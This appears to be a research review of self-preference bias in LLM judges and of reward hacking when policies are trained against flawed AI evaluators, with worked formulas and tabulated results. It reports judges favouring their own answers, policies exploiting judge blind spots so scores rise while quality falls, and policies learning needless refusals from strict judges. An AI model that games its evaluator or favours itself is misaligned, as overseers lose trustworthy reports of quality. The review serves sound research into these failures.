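A judge that compares its own answer with another model's may favour its own. Swapping the order of the two answers will not reveal this, because the judge's answer is the same text in either position. The judge shows self-preference only if it favours its own answer more than the answer's quality warrants. This is hard to measure because strong models often do write the better answer, so a judge that often picks its own answer may be either biased or correct.

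### Recognising one's own text

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, asked whether judges favour their own text because they recognise it. They took 1,000 news articles from each of two datasets, XSUM and CNN/DailyMail, which include a human-written summary of every article. They then had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 summarise the articles. They showed each model its own summary next to one from another source, without labelling either. In one prompt they asked the model which summary was better, and in another they asked which one it had written. They ran each prompt with the summaries in both orders and averaged the probabilities.

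GPT-4 picked out its own summaries with 73.5 percent accuracy, against 50 percent for guessing. Llama 2 could tell its summaries from human ones but not from those of the GPT models.

All three models also tended to prefer their own summaries. Suppose GPT-4 prefers its summaries to GPT-3.5's with an average probability of 0.7. If GPT-3.5 judged by the same standard, it would prefer its own with an average probability of 0.3, and the two figures would add up to one. For every pair of models, the actual sum was more than one, so on some articles each model preferred its own summary. By any common standard, at least one of the two was wrong in those cases, but the sum doesn't show which, and the researchers had no human ratings to compare against.

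"LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations" tested whether self-recognition causes self-preference by fine-tuning GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on 500 articles to pick out their own summaries. This raised their accuracy above 90 percent. On other articles, self-preference rose roughly linearly with self-recognition, even when the training and test articles came from different datasets.

Judges slightly preferred the summaries written before fine-tuning, so better writing probably doesn't justify the fine-tuned models' stronger preference for their own work. To test whether fine-tuning of any kind would shift both self-recognition and self-preference, the researchers trained further models on unrelated tasks, such as choosing the summary with more vowels or always answering "1". These models showed the same linear relationship between the two measures.

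That result is consistent with a causal link, but it doesn't rule out a third factor. Fine-tuning also made the judges more confident in their pairwise choices, and the recognition and preference scores are both averages of those confidences, so higher confidence could raise both. Panickssery and colleagues claim only initial evidence that recognition causes the preference.

A commenter on the forum post *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, which summarises the study, suggests how a judge could favour its own answers without recognising them. To evaluate an answer, a judge in effect answers the question itself and compares the two. Two copies of one model will agree more often than two different models, so a judge will more often approve an answer from a copy of itself.

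### Familiar text

Another explanation is that judges favour text they find predictable, whoever wrote it. The usual measure of predictability is perplexity. For a text of n tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ ln p(token))

where p(token) is the probability that the model gave to each token, given the text before it. A model that gives every token a probability of 0.5 has a perplexity of 2 on that text, and at 0.25 the perplexity is 4. A model's own writing usually has low perplexity for that model, since it consists of tokens the model considered likely.

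*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) tested this explanation with Chatbot Arena, a collection of 33,000 conversations in which people saw answers from two models and voted. It first measured self-preference in eight judges. GPT-4 agreed with people in 94.5 percent of pairs (1,852 of 1,960) when they preferred its own answer, but in only 42.5 percent (118 of 278) when they preferred the other model's. This gap of 52 percentage points was the largest among the eight judges. Vicuna-13B and Koala-13B, two early open models, also showed a marked bias, while three other judges tended to underrate their own answers.

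The researchers then grouped the pairs by the difference in perplexity between the two answers, and compared the judge's choices with people's in each group. Of the six judges whose perplexities they could compute, four favoured the more predictable answer more strongly than people did. For most of the judges, this pattern was about the same whether or not one of the answers was the judge's own. This suggests that a judge favours its own answers only because they are more predictable to it.

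The test left out GPT-4, the judge with the largest bias, because OpenAI does not release the probabilities needed to compute perplexity. Wataoka and colleagues added newer Llama models and found the same excess sensitivity to perplexity, but those models judged only other models' answers.

They also describe a case that perplexity may not explain. A user asked for a list of blue items. GPT-3.5 gave one, while GPT-4 first explained that it could not see physical objects. People preferred the direct list, but GPT-4 preferred its own answer. Wataoka and colleagues suggest that a capable judge comparing two good answers may choose the one that better follows the policies it learned in training. The model would then write and judge by the same standard, so it could prefer its own answer even if it neither recognised the text nor found it especially predictable.

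Later work finds that familiarity explains only part of the bias. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), which compares answers in different languages, found a correlation of only about −0.3 to −0.4 between perplexity and the preferences of M-Prometheus-14B, a model built for evaluation. In a straight-line fit, perplexity would therefore account for about 9 to 16 percent of the variation in those preferences. The model also favoured English over Chinese when the difference in perplexity was the same.

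*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) divides answers into four groups by perplexity and measures self-preference within the most familiar quarter, using a ratio where values above 1 indicate self-preference. The ratio was only 1.03 on health questions but 1.48 on coding problems, so familiarity did not account for the bias in coding. It reached 1.88 for coding answers that the judge recognised as its own. However, a quarter is a broad group, and the judge's own answers may still be the most predictable ones in it.

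### Authorship labels

A judge's preference may also change when it is told who wrote an answer. When Panickssery and colleagues labelled the XSUM summaries with the wrong authors, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched to preferring the summary labelled as their own. Llama 2 showed no clear change on XSUM, and none of the judges did on CNN/DailyMail.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, separated the effect of the label from that of the writing by having the judges evaluate material that no model had written. Ten models each made 30 selections of 20 story elements from the same list of 200 prepared sentences. Their choices differed enough that a simple classifier could identify the model behind a selection about half the time, five times the rate of guessing.

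The models then scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7 for qualities such as originality and coherence, without being told who had made them. Seven of the ten gave their own selections higher average scores than the rest. Kimi K2.6 did so by 1.09 points and GPT-5.5 by 0.86, while Grok 4.3 scored its own selections 0.67 points lower. But nearly every judge rated Kimi K2.6's selections highly. The researchers adjusted statistically for each judge's severity and for the general quality of each model's selections. They also dropped two judges that gave almost every selection one of two adjacent scores. After these changes, the average self-preference was 0.003 points.

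The average effect can be near zero even when individual judges are biased, because opposite biases cancel out. When Chae and colleagues let the effect differ between judges, they again found no significant average effect, but it varied by around half a point between judges.

In a second experiment, the researchers matched selections that a judge had scored almost equally, and told the judge that each was either "your own selection" or the work of another language model. The label was false half the time. Selections labelled as the judge's own scored 0.43 points higher, and the true author had no detectable effect on the score. All ten judges gave higher scores under the self-label. Six raised the scores of work labelled as their own and lowered the scores of work labelled as another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 only raised scores under the self-label, and GPT-5.5 only lowered scores under the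 other label.

The effect was smaller and less uniform on 90 research proposals that the models had written. A self-label raised the overall score by about 0.2 on a ten-point scale. It also raised the novelty and excitement scores but lowered the feasibility score.

Chae and colleagues regard these results as evidence against the familiarity explanation. They are right that familiarity cannot explain why a label changes the score of identical text. The blind experiment is weaker evidence, because all the selections used the same 200 sentences and the researchers did not measure how predictable each selection was to each judge.

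Prompts for preference labelling rarely name the author of an answer, so authorship labels are easy to avoid. They are more likely to matter when a model criticises and revises its own reply, because the prompt usually presents the reply as the model's own.

Anthropic has measured a related tendency with Bloom, an open-source tool that generates test scenarios for a chosen behaviour and scores the resulting conversations. Anthropic tested whether 16 models favoured themselves in decision-making tasks, using 100 conversations per model. The behaviour scored at least 7 out of 10 in 43 percent of conversations for Claude Opus 4.5 and in 53 to 61 percent for most of OpenAI's models. Claude Sonnet 4 showed less of this bias when it reasoned more, mainly because it noticed the conflict of interest and declined to judge its own option.

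Claude Opus 4.1 designed these scenarios and scored the results, so any leniency towards other Claude models would have lowered the Claude figures. Its scores correlated well with human scores (0.86) on 40 conversations, but these covered many behaviours and were too few to detect a modest leniency towards one family of models. The test also differs from answer grading, because a model that chooses itself for a task may not overrate its own answer when it sees two unlabelled texts.

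### Allowing for quality

Comparing a judge with human votes does not fully separate justified self-preference from bias, because noise in the votes can produce the same pattern as bias. Suppose a model writes the better answer in 90 percent of pairs, and each voter picks the worse answer 10 percent of the time. Votes then favour the model in 82 percent of pairs and its opponents in 18 percent, and half of the votes for opponents are mistakes. A judge that always picks the better answer would agree with 99 percent of the votes for the model and 50 percent of the votes against it. On the measure used by Wataoka and colleagues, that judge would have a bias of 0.49, the difference between the two rates.

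In the study's data, people preferred GPT-4's answer in 88 percent of the pairs counted, so voters' errors could account for much of GPT-4's score of 0.520. How much depends on how often voters were wrong, which the data do not show.

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, used regression to compare answers of equal quality. Nine models answered 596 prompts, and three trained annotators rated each answer on up to six qualities, such as completeness and correctness. The same nine models then rated the answers. The regression predicts a judge's score as

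score = α + δ + β × human score + γ × own + λ × family + η + error

Here α is a constant, δ measures the judge's general leniency, β measures how closely its scores follow human ones, and η adjusts for differences between the rated qualities. "Own" is 1 if the judge wrote the answer and 0 otherwise. "Family" is 1 if another model from the judge's family wrote it and 0 otherwise. γ is the extra score a judge gives its own answer over an equally good answer from an unrelated model, and λ is the extra score it gives an answer from another model in its family.

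In the researchers' example, β is 0.8, γ is 0.25 and the other terms are zero. If people rate two answers 0.5 each, the judge gives its own answer 0.65 and the other 0.40. If the judge's answers are worse than its rival's, the 0.25 bonus can make the two sets of scores equal, and a comparison without human ratings would not reveal the bias.

GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated their own answers, while Llama 3 8B underrated its own. GPT and Claude judges also overrated other models in their own families, but Llama and Mistral judges did not. The effects were small, but the judges gave almost every model high scores, and a bonus of about 0.02 was as large as the difference between the scores of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

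The main findings held when Spiliopoulou and colleagues controlled for answer length, removed the weakest models, or replaced the human ratings with ratings from unrelated models. But the method still depends on the reference ratings to capture all the relevant quality. If annotators miss a real advantage of GPT-4o's answers and GPT-4o detects it when judging, the regression counts that advantage as bias. The same happens if the judge scores a style higher that people don't care about and also writes in that style.

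### The judge's own wrong answers

A judge can vote for its own wrong answer simply because it fails to detect the error, and it is especially likely to miss errors on questions it got wrong itself. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov et al., 2026) therefore compares how often a judge votes for its own wrong answer with how often it votes for another model's wrong answer to the same question.

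They start from the difference between how often a judge votes for itself and how often it deserves to win. Let accuracy be the share of pairs in which the judge's answer really is better. Then

bias = (1 − accuracy) × self-votes when wrong − accuracy × (1 − self-votes when right)

The first term is the probability that the judge's answer is worse and the judge votes for it anyway. The second is the probability that its answer is better and it votes for the other one. Suppose accuracy is 0.6, and the judge votes for its own answer with probability 0.45 when that answer is worse and 0.80 when it is better. The first term is then 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.18, the second is 0.6 × 0.20 = 0.12, and the bias is the difference, 0.06. Counting votes gives the same figure, since the judge votes for its own answer 66 percent of the time and that answer is better 60 percent of the time.

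This total can be positive or negative even when the judge has no preference. A judge that tossed a coin would have a bias of −0.10 at an accuracy of 0.6 and +0.20 at an accuracy of 0.3. Roytburg and colleagues therefore concentrate on a judge's votes for its own wrong answers. But this figure also needs a baseline, because the coin-tossing judge would vote for its own wrong answer half the time, more often than the judge in the example.

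To supply one, the researchers keep the question and the better answer fixed and replace the judge's wrong answer with one from another model:

excess = P(vote for own wrong answer) − P(vote for another model's wrong answer)

If the judge in the example votes for other models' wrong answers with probability 0.41, the excess is 0.04. The remaining 0.41 reflects the judge's ordinary difficulty with the question. When several other models failed on the same question, the researchers averaged over those models.

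They reproduced four earlier studies in this way, with 16 models, nine datasets and 37,448 evaluation pairs. They identified wrong answers in mathematics, multiple-choice questions and programming by exact matching or by running the code. For open-ended tasks, they took the oracle labels from other language models. The table gives results for AlpacaEval, where "wrong" means that the oracle preferred the other answer, and for MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions.

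| Task | Judge | Votes for own wrong answer | Excess, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | Qwen2.5-0.5B | 49.8% | −0.2 |
| AlpacaEval | Qwen2.5-7B | 37.6% | 4.9 |
| AlpacaEval | Qwen2.5-14B | 24.9% | 9.2 |
| AlpacaEval | Qwen2.5-32B | 22.3% | 11.9 |
| AlpacaEval | Gemma-2-9b | 43.5% | 22.9 |
| MMLU | Qwen2.5-3B | 53.9% | 2.8 |
| MMLU | Qwen2.5-7B | 52.8% | 10.3 |
| MMLU | Qwen2.5-32B | 67.6% | 17.1 |
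| MMLU | Qwen2.5-72B | 62.0% | 19.3 |

Qwen2.5-0.5B behaves like the coin-tossing judge. It chooses the worse answer half the time, whether that answer is its own or another model's. Gemma-2-9b chooses its own worse answer at a similar rate, but more than half of that rate is specific to its own answers.

The excess grows with the size of the Qwen model on both tasks. On AlpacaEval, the larger judges vote for their own worse answers less often, but a larger share of those votes depends on authorship, rising from 13 percent for the 7-billion-parameter model to 53 percent for the 32-billion one. The trend is less regular in programming and mathematics, where the largest Qwen models have only a few dozen wrong answers to test.

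#### The 89.6 percent figure

In their introduction, Roytburg and colleagues attribute 89.6 percent of measured self-preference to the judges' uncertainty, and they conclude that only 10.4 percent exceeds the baseline. Their results support this reading. The table gives the percentage by which the control reduced each judge's figure, and the plain average of these reductions is 89.6 percent over the 50 results outside news summarisation. The abstract, however, attaches the 89.6 percent to the results that stayed statistically significant, as if that much of the self-preference had survived the control.

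That average includes reductions of more than 100 percent, which occur when a judge favours other models' wrong answers over its own. Counting each of these as 100 percent lowers the average to about 85 percent. The average also does not describe a typical judge. About half of the individual results remained statistically significant after the control, which removed less than half of Gemma-2-9b's measured self-preference on AlpacaEval.

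The four results on news summaries bear directly on the work of Panickssery and colleagues, and all four are strongly negative. On XSUM, GPT-4 voted for its own inferior summaries 47.2 percent of the time, 22.8 points less often than for other models' inferior summaries. But those other models included the newer DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B. A summary from one of them might lose to the same opponent and still be better than GPT-4's, which would make the excess negative even if GPT-4 had no bias against its own summaries. The comparison therefore weakens the original finding but doesn't refute it.

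#### What remains

The excess shows that authorship matters, but not why. One possible cause is that the same false belief affects both the judge's answer and its vote. Roytburg and colleagues partly tested this by using only substitutes with the same wrong final answer as the judge. Averaged over the three tasks with checkable answers, the excess for Qwen2.5-32B was 11.6 points with all substitutes and 11.8 with only these. For Qwen2.5-72B it fell from 12.8 to 7.9, and for Llama 3.3 70B it rose from 4.4 to 13.5. A shared wrong conclusion therefore doesn't account for the excess in these larger judges. It could still come from the familiar wording of their own reasoning, or from recognizing the answer as their own.

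Asking the judge to write out its reasoning before voting eliminated the excess for Qwen2.5-7B on MMLU but doubled it to 18.9 points in mathematics.

The part that the control removes still matters to a developer who needs accurate labels. On AlpacaEval, Qwen2.5-7B chooses its own answer 38 percent of the time when that answer is worse, and chooses another model's worse answer about 33 percent of the time. Replacing it with an unrelated judge of similar ability would remove the five-point difference but leave most of the errors.

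### Which pairs self-preference can affect

The harm that self-preference does in training depends on who wrote the two answers. In log-odds, the scale used earlier for position bias, a judge's preference for answer A over answer B is roughly

quality gap + s × (own_A − own_B) + k × (ln perplexity_B − ln perplexity_A)

where "own" is 1 for an answer by the judge and 0 otherwise, s is the bonus for authorship, and k is the judge's taste for familiar text.

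When one policy writes both answers, the authorship term is zero. If the policy and the judge are the same model, both answers get the bonus and it cancels out. If they are different models, neither gets it. One policy wrote both answers in the pairs that Bai and colleagues labelled. Lee and colleagues' judges also didn't choose between their own answer and someone else's, since the pairs came from other companies.

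The familiarity term does not cancel, because two answers from the same policy usually differ in probability. Suppose they are equally good, but the judge's perplexity is 2 for answer A and 4 for answer B. With k at 0.5, the log-odds for A are 0.35, and the soft label is 0.59 instead of 0.50. A preference model trained on such labels can learn to reward predictable text.

If a judge that prefers predictable text is also a copy of the policy, it prefers answers that the policy is already likely to write. Training on its labels makes those answers more likely, much like the form of self-rewarding training that uses the policy's own log-probabilities as the reward. The policy could lose variety and unusual good answers even if the judge has no preference for its own authorship. A judge from an unrelated model family assigns different probabilities to text, but these probably partly match the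 policy's because both models learned from similar text.

A judge's preference for its own answers matters when the answers come from several models. Developers may pair a policy's answer with one from a stronger model, or combine answers from many models for variety. Suppose the judge wrote answer A, which is worse than B by 0.4 in log-odds, and it adds 0.6 to the log-odds of its own answers. An unbiased judge would give A a 0.40 probability of being better, but this judge gives it 0.55, so the label favours the worse answer.

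The preference model isn't given the author of each answer, but it can learn features typical of the judge's writing, such as opening with caveats, and then reward them in any answer. If the judge is a different model from the policy, the policy's style moves towards the judge's. If the judge is a copy of the policy, the labels understate how much better the stronger model's answers are, so the policy learns less from them.

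Even with a single model, repeated training can create pairs in which the judge wrote only one of the answers. This happens when the judge is a saved copy of an early policy and compares an answer from that version with one from a later version. If the judge favored its own text, that preference would count against whatever the policy had learned since the copy was saved.

### Judges related through training data

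Choosing a judge with different weights removes self-preference in the strict sense, but the judge may still favour a related model, as in the family bias that Spiliopoulou and colleagues found. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) studies panels in which no judge scores its own output, so any such preference must be for other models in the judge's family. It also cites evidence that judges favour models that are functionally similar to them, which need not come from the same company.

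Not all judges favour models from their own family. Roytburg and colleagues repeated their analysis without substitute answers from the judge's own family, and the results barely changed. If their judges had favoured models from their own family as well as themselves, removing those substitutes should have increased the excess. This is compatible with the results of Spiliopoulou and colleagues, who found family bias in GPT and Claude judges but not in Llama ones, because most of Roytburg and colleagues' judges were Qwen, Llama and Gemma models.

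A policy can also become related to a judge through its training data. Developers often fine-tune a smaller model, the student, on answers written by a stronger one. If they then use the stronger model or a related model as the judge, it evaluates a student that has learned to write like it. *Preference Leakage* (2025) calls this a form of contamination and finds that judges were clearly biased towards their own students. The bias was greater for smaller students and for some types of question. It was especially hard to detect on subjective questions, where there is no correct answer to compare with the verdict.

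A model trained on a judge's answers can differ from the judge in weights, size and developer. Suppose a company trains a policy on GPT-4o's answers, then uses GPT-4o to compare that policy's answers with those of a rival trained on human writing. If GPT-4o prefers its own style, the first policy would benefit even though GPT-4o wrote neither answer. If both answers come from the first policy, GPT-4o may choose the one closer to its own style, and reinforcement learning would then train the policy to imitate GPT-4o further, as fine-tuning did.

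The same problem can affect the final evaluation, as in the earlier experiment where GPT-4o both labelled the small judge's training examples and graded the policies. To find such links, a developer has to check where the policy's fine-tuning data and the judge's training labels came from, as well as which company made each model. A panel of judges from several model families can still share a bias if the judges learned from the same model's answers.

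## Training against a flawed evaluator

A judge that overrates 2 percent of a model's answers measures that model slightly inaccurately. Using the same judge as a source of reward can do far more damage, because training makes highly rated answers more common whether or not they deserve the rating. The overrated answers then become a growing share of the model's output.

### How a small error grows

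The penalised objective that Lee and colleagues used at Google shows how this happens. A policy trained all the way to the optimum of that objective would give each answer a probability proportional to

old probability × e^(k × score)

where k = (1 − β) / β. Their β of 0.05 makes k equal to 19. A weaker penalty means a larger k and more pressure towards high scores.

Suppose 60 percent of a policy's answers are correct, and the judge scores them 0.80. Another 38 percent are plainly wrong and score 0.30. The last 2 percent are just as wrong, but the judge scores them 0.95.

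| k | Correct | Plainly wrong | Wrong but overrated | Judge's average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (untrained) | 60% | 38% | 2% | 0.61 |
| 5 | 89% | 5% | 6% | 0.79 |
| 10 | 87% | 0.4% | 13% | 0.82 |
| 20 | 60% | 0% | 40% | 0.86 |
| 30 | 25% | 0% | 75% | 0.91 |

In a test of the untrained policy, the judge's error adds only 0.013 to the average score. Early training helps because it removes the plainly wrong answers. After that, overrated answers displace the correct ones, while the average score the judge gives keeps rising.

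A policy can carry a grader's errors over to new questions only if those errors follow a pattern it can learn. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained policies with 7 and 8 billion parameters to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". An accepted answer earned a reward of 1, a rejected answer 0, and "I don't know" 0.5. One artificial grader accepted 35 percent of wrong answers, with no pattern to which ones. After training, the grader accepted 83 to 85 percent of the policy's wrong answers to the training questions, but only 35 to 36 percent of its wrong answers to new questions, which is the rate expected by chance. The policy had memorised rewarded mistakes for individual questions.

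Errors about a whole category had a different effect. The 750 training questions included 12 about capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia, that the Llama policy answered correctly. A strict judge rejected 11 of those answers. After training, the policy refused 98 percent of the former-state questions it had previously answered correctly, even though none of them had appeared in training. The policy could still produce most of these answers. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", policies trained with strict judges gave the right capital for about 95 percent of the questions they had refused.

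Yue and Vance tested whether the 12 verdicts caused the refusals by copying one judge's rejections and changing only those 12 by hand. The Llama policy refused 31 percent of the unseen former-state capitals when none of the 12 were rejected, 85 percent when four were, and 97 percent when all 12 were.

The policy also widened the gap in the judge's errors. One judge rejected 84 percent of correct answers about former states and 46 percent of those about present-day states. The policy trained with it had refusal rates of 89 percent for former states and 5 percent for present-day states. Overall accuracy and the overall refusal rate did not reveal the lost answers about former states, because policies trained with random rejections at the same rate refused about as many questions they could have answered correctly.

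### Pass rates on computer tasks

A second check on the same attempts can show whether a rising reward reflects real progress. *SeekJudge* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained agents to operate a computer through its screen. During training, the judge that supplied the reward evaluated each attempt at a task, and so did OSWorld, a benchmark that checks results with written rules. The policy was Qwen3-VL-8B, and the tasks involved a web browser, presentation software and the operating system.

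| Source of reward | Rise in its own pass rate | Rise by the rules | Unconfirmed rise | Lead over the rules, start | Lead over the rules, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 16.0 | 16.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| SeekJudge | 13.7 | 9.5 | 4.2 | 8.2 | 12.4 |
| CUAJudge | 30.1 | 5.1 | 25.0 | −7.4 | 17.7 |
| OS-Themis | 7.9 | 5.0 | 2.9 | −16.9 | −13.9 |

Averaged across the three kinds of task, CUAJudge's pass rate rose by 30.1 percentage points over 75 training steps, but the rules confirmed only 5.1 of those points. CUAJudge was stricter than the rules before training, so comparing pass rates then would have made it look cautious.

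CUAJudge examines many screenshots in one pass, which may have contributed to its errors. Wan and colleagues tested it on cases where a single screenshot was enough to determine the outcome, and always included that screenshot. Adding others from the same attempt reduced its precision, the share of accepted attempts that had succeeded, from 56 to 45 percent. SeekJudge instead keeps a written timeline of the attempt and examines at most two screenshots at a time.

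A judge can stay close to an independent check and still produce a weak policy when used for training. OS-Themis had the smallest unconfirmed rise, but its policy improved no more than CUAJudge's did. On held-out tasks, the policy trained with SeekJudge succeeded 31.6 percent of the time, compared with 30.2 percent for the rules, 25.6 percent for OS-Themis and 25.1 percent for CUAJudge.

The rules make mistakes too. On another set of about 1,000 attempts, they disagreed with a different AI judge 71 times. A person who didn't know which verdicts came from the judge agreed with it in 48 of those cases. Some of the rise that the rules didn't confirm may therefore be real success.

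The comparison also favours SeekJudge, because the researchers had fitted part of its scoring to the rules' verdicts on about 1,000 attempts by untrained policies in the same environments. In one setting they removed that advantage, and the resulting policy still succeeded 36.5 percent of the time, against 30.4 percent for the one trained on the rules. They did not report the unconfirmed rise for that run.

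### Two judges that diverge

Most open-ended tasks have no rules to check answers against, so researchers use a stronger judge instead. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 policies on medical and scientific questions. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini supplied the reward by marking each answer against a list of criteria. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the policy's answers on a separate benchmark. Claude costs 20 times as much per token, so the researchers used it only for these checks.

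For the 8-billion-parameter policy on medical questions, the scores given by Claude and GPT-4o-mini both rose at first. Claude's score peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's climbed to 72 percent. The gap between them widened from 29 to 44 points. On scientific questions, Claude's score fell by about 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

A constant bias cannot explain this. Suppose one judge always adds a to an answer's true quality and the other always adds b:

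(quality + a) − (quality + b) = a − b

The gap is the same for every policy. A constant bias also has no effect on training, because adding the same amount to every score multiplies every e^(k × score) by the same factor, which cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one.

By contrast, when a judge is biased towards one kind of answer, its average error grows as those answers become more common. This happens in the worked example even though the judge always overrates them by the same 0.65. The gap between two judges' scores can also widen harmlessly if one judge's scores rise faster as quality improves. Both scores would still move in the same direction, so the strongest sign of reward hacking is that one score falls while the other rises.

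Even that does not prove hacking, because Claude's own errors might change as the policy changes, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. Their results on individual criteria do support the hacking explanation. Late in training, GPT-4o-mini often marked criteria as met that Claude marked as missed, while the reverse happened on at most 3.1 percent of criteria. The policy's answers had also become more uniform and relied heavily on templates.

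#### Dropping criteria at random

The paper is named after its remedy, which removes a random share of the criteria from the reward at each training step. All the answers to a prompt are marked on the same criteria, so their scores remain comparable. A habit that satisfies only one criterion therefore earns a reward only some of the time.

Suppose each criterion is dropped with probability f, and c is the amount by which an answer leads its group's average on a criterion, after weighting. The answer's total lead then has

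mean = (1 − f) × Σ c
variance = f(1 − f) × Σ c²

Suppose one answer leads by 4 on a single criterion and another leads by 1 on each of four criteria. When f is 0.5, both have a mean lead of 2, but the standard deviation is 2 for the first and 1 for the second. The single-criterion lead therefore gives a noisier training signal, which should slow the policy's progress towards it. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition and have not established that it explains their results.

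The table compares ordinary training with training that drops about half the criteria. The scores are averages over steps 400 to 600.

| Task and policy size | Claude's score, ordinary | Claude's score, dropout | Gap, ordinary | Gap, dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, 8B | 28.2 | 30.1 | 40.3 | 38.4 |
| Medical, 4B | 23.2 | 26.2 | 46.9 | 44.4 |
| Medical, 1.7B | 16.3 | 16.3 | 50.0 | 52.5 |
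| Science, 8B | 50.4 | 57.4 | 37.2 | 29.5 |
| Science, 4B | 41.6 | 43.7 | 46.6 | 43.2 |
| Science, 1.7B | 34.4 | 37.8 | 48.1 | 43.9 |

Dropout helped in five of the six settings, but most of the gap remained. Each result also comes from a single training run. Similar criteria can make dropout less effective, because one may remain when another is dropped. If three criteria test for the same thing, independent dropout at 50 percent removes all three only 12.5 percent of the time. Dropping them as a group removes all three half the time, and this improved the results further.

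Dropout mainly slowed the decline. Peak scores were about the same with and without it. On science, the ordinary run peaked at 67.5 percent, while training with dropout later averaged 57.4 percent, so stopping the ordinary run at its peak would have produced a better policy. But finding the peak requires the stronger judge, because the training reward stayed near 95 percent on science and 98 percent on medicine even as scores fell. A similar rise and fall may explain the over-training that Bai and colleagues saw in Constitutional AI.

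### A judge's ability and its lead over the policy

A better judge should be harder to exploit, but it is less clear whether this depends on its absolute ability or its advantage over the policy. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) compared these explanations by training small Qwen2.5 policies on grade-school math problems, using 12 combinations of policy and judge. The frozen judges saw each solution but not the correct answer.

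No combination raised the policy's average accuracy on held-out problems by more than four percentage points at any check, although the judges accepted more and more answers. In the worst case for a Qwen judge, acceptance rose from 68 to 100 percent while accuracy fell from 33 to 9 percent. Using the known correct answers to assign rewards, instead of a judge, improved the 1.5-billion-parameter policy by 5.4 points but produced no clear gain for the 0.5-billion-parameter one, so the judge may not be why the smaller policy failed to improve.

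Wang measured a judge's ability before training as the probability that it scores a random correct solution above a random wrong one, a measure known as AUC. A judge that guesses has an AUC of 0.5. The damage is measured by the fooled fraction,

(F − F₀) / (1 − F₀)

where F₀ is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts at the start and F is the share it accepts later. The fraction is 0 if nothing has changed and 1 if every wrong answer passes.

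Judges with a higher AUC tended to have a lower fooled fraction late in training (rank correlation −0.69, 95 percent interval −0.94 to −0.14). The judge's lead over the policy had a weaker rank correlation with the fooled fraction, −0.30, and the interval included zero.

One planned comparison tested the two explanations against each other. Wang defined the lead as the log-odds of the judge's AUC minus the log-odds of the policy's accuracy. A 3-billion-parameter judge had a lead of 2.40 over the smaller policy, and a 7-billion-parameter judge had a lead of 1.49 over the larger one. The 3-billion judge's fooled fraction reached one half about 3.5 times sooner than the 7-billion judge's, and it levelled off at 0.82 compared with 0.41. If the lead were decisive, the 3-billion judge should have held up at least as long as the 7-billion judge.

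This favours absolute ability, but not conclusively. Wang tested only two policies, and for any one policy, a more able judge also has a larger lead over it. Formal tests could not separate the effect of ability from that of the lead. Nearly all the judges were also at least as large as the policy they judged, and the single exception solved problems about as well as its policy, so the study provides little evidence about judges that are clearly weaker.

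*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) studies that harder case, with a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class policy and a weaker Flash Lite judge. It reports that reward hacking gets worse when the judge is weaker than the policy. But weakening the judge for a fixed policy reduces both its ability and its lead over the policy, so this result fits either explanation. Adding a critic that argues against the policy's answers reduced the hacking, as long as the researchers limited the length of the critiques. Otherwise, the critic could also learn to exploit the judge.

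A judge that does well on tests can still be exploited during training. Wang cites work by Huang and colleagues in which this happened to more accurate judges of mathematics, especially those fine-tuned for the task.

### Does a judge from another family help?

A judge from another model family might not share the policy's mistakes, which would make the judge harder to exploit. Testing this requires training the same policy twice, once with a judge from its own family and once with an equally able judge from another. A brief search found no such experiment.

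Wang's results come closest. The table shows the judges used with the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy, in order of AUC.

| Judge | AUC before training | Fooled fraction, steps 101–150 | Steps until it reached 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.740 | 0.98 | 14 |
| OLMo-2 1B | 0.759 | 0.99 | 13 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.762 | 0.83 | 19 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.829 | 0.85 | 17 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.842 | 0.67 | 23 |
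| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.844 | 0.82 | 17 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.885 | 0.37 | 49 |

Among the judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the one from the policy's own family held up best, but it was also the most accurate. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B had almost the same AUC, and Llama, the one from a different family than the policy, did better. This is weak evidence for using a different family, because OLMo-2 1B and Llama 3.2 3B also had nearly equal AUCs and differed just as much, although neither was related to the policy. Something other than AUC and family clearly affects how well a judge holds up.

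Yue and Vance tried judges from four developers on both a Qwen and a Llama policy. At the strictest setting, the Qwen judge caused the greatest loss of former-state capitals in both policies, 82 percent for Qwen and 98 percent for Llama. A weakness specific to related models would not explain why the Qwen judge also caused the greatest loss in the Llama policy.

The judges also tended to reject the same correct answers. When one judge rejected a correct answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it in 76 to 88 percent of cases. The two policies still lost 85 and 95 percent of the capitals under a majority vote of five judges. They lost none under Claude Sonnet 5.5, a far stronger judge.

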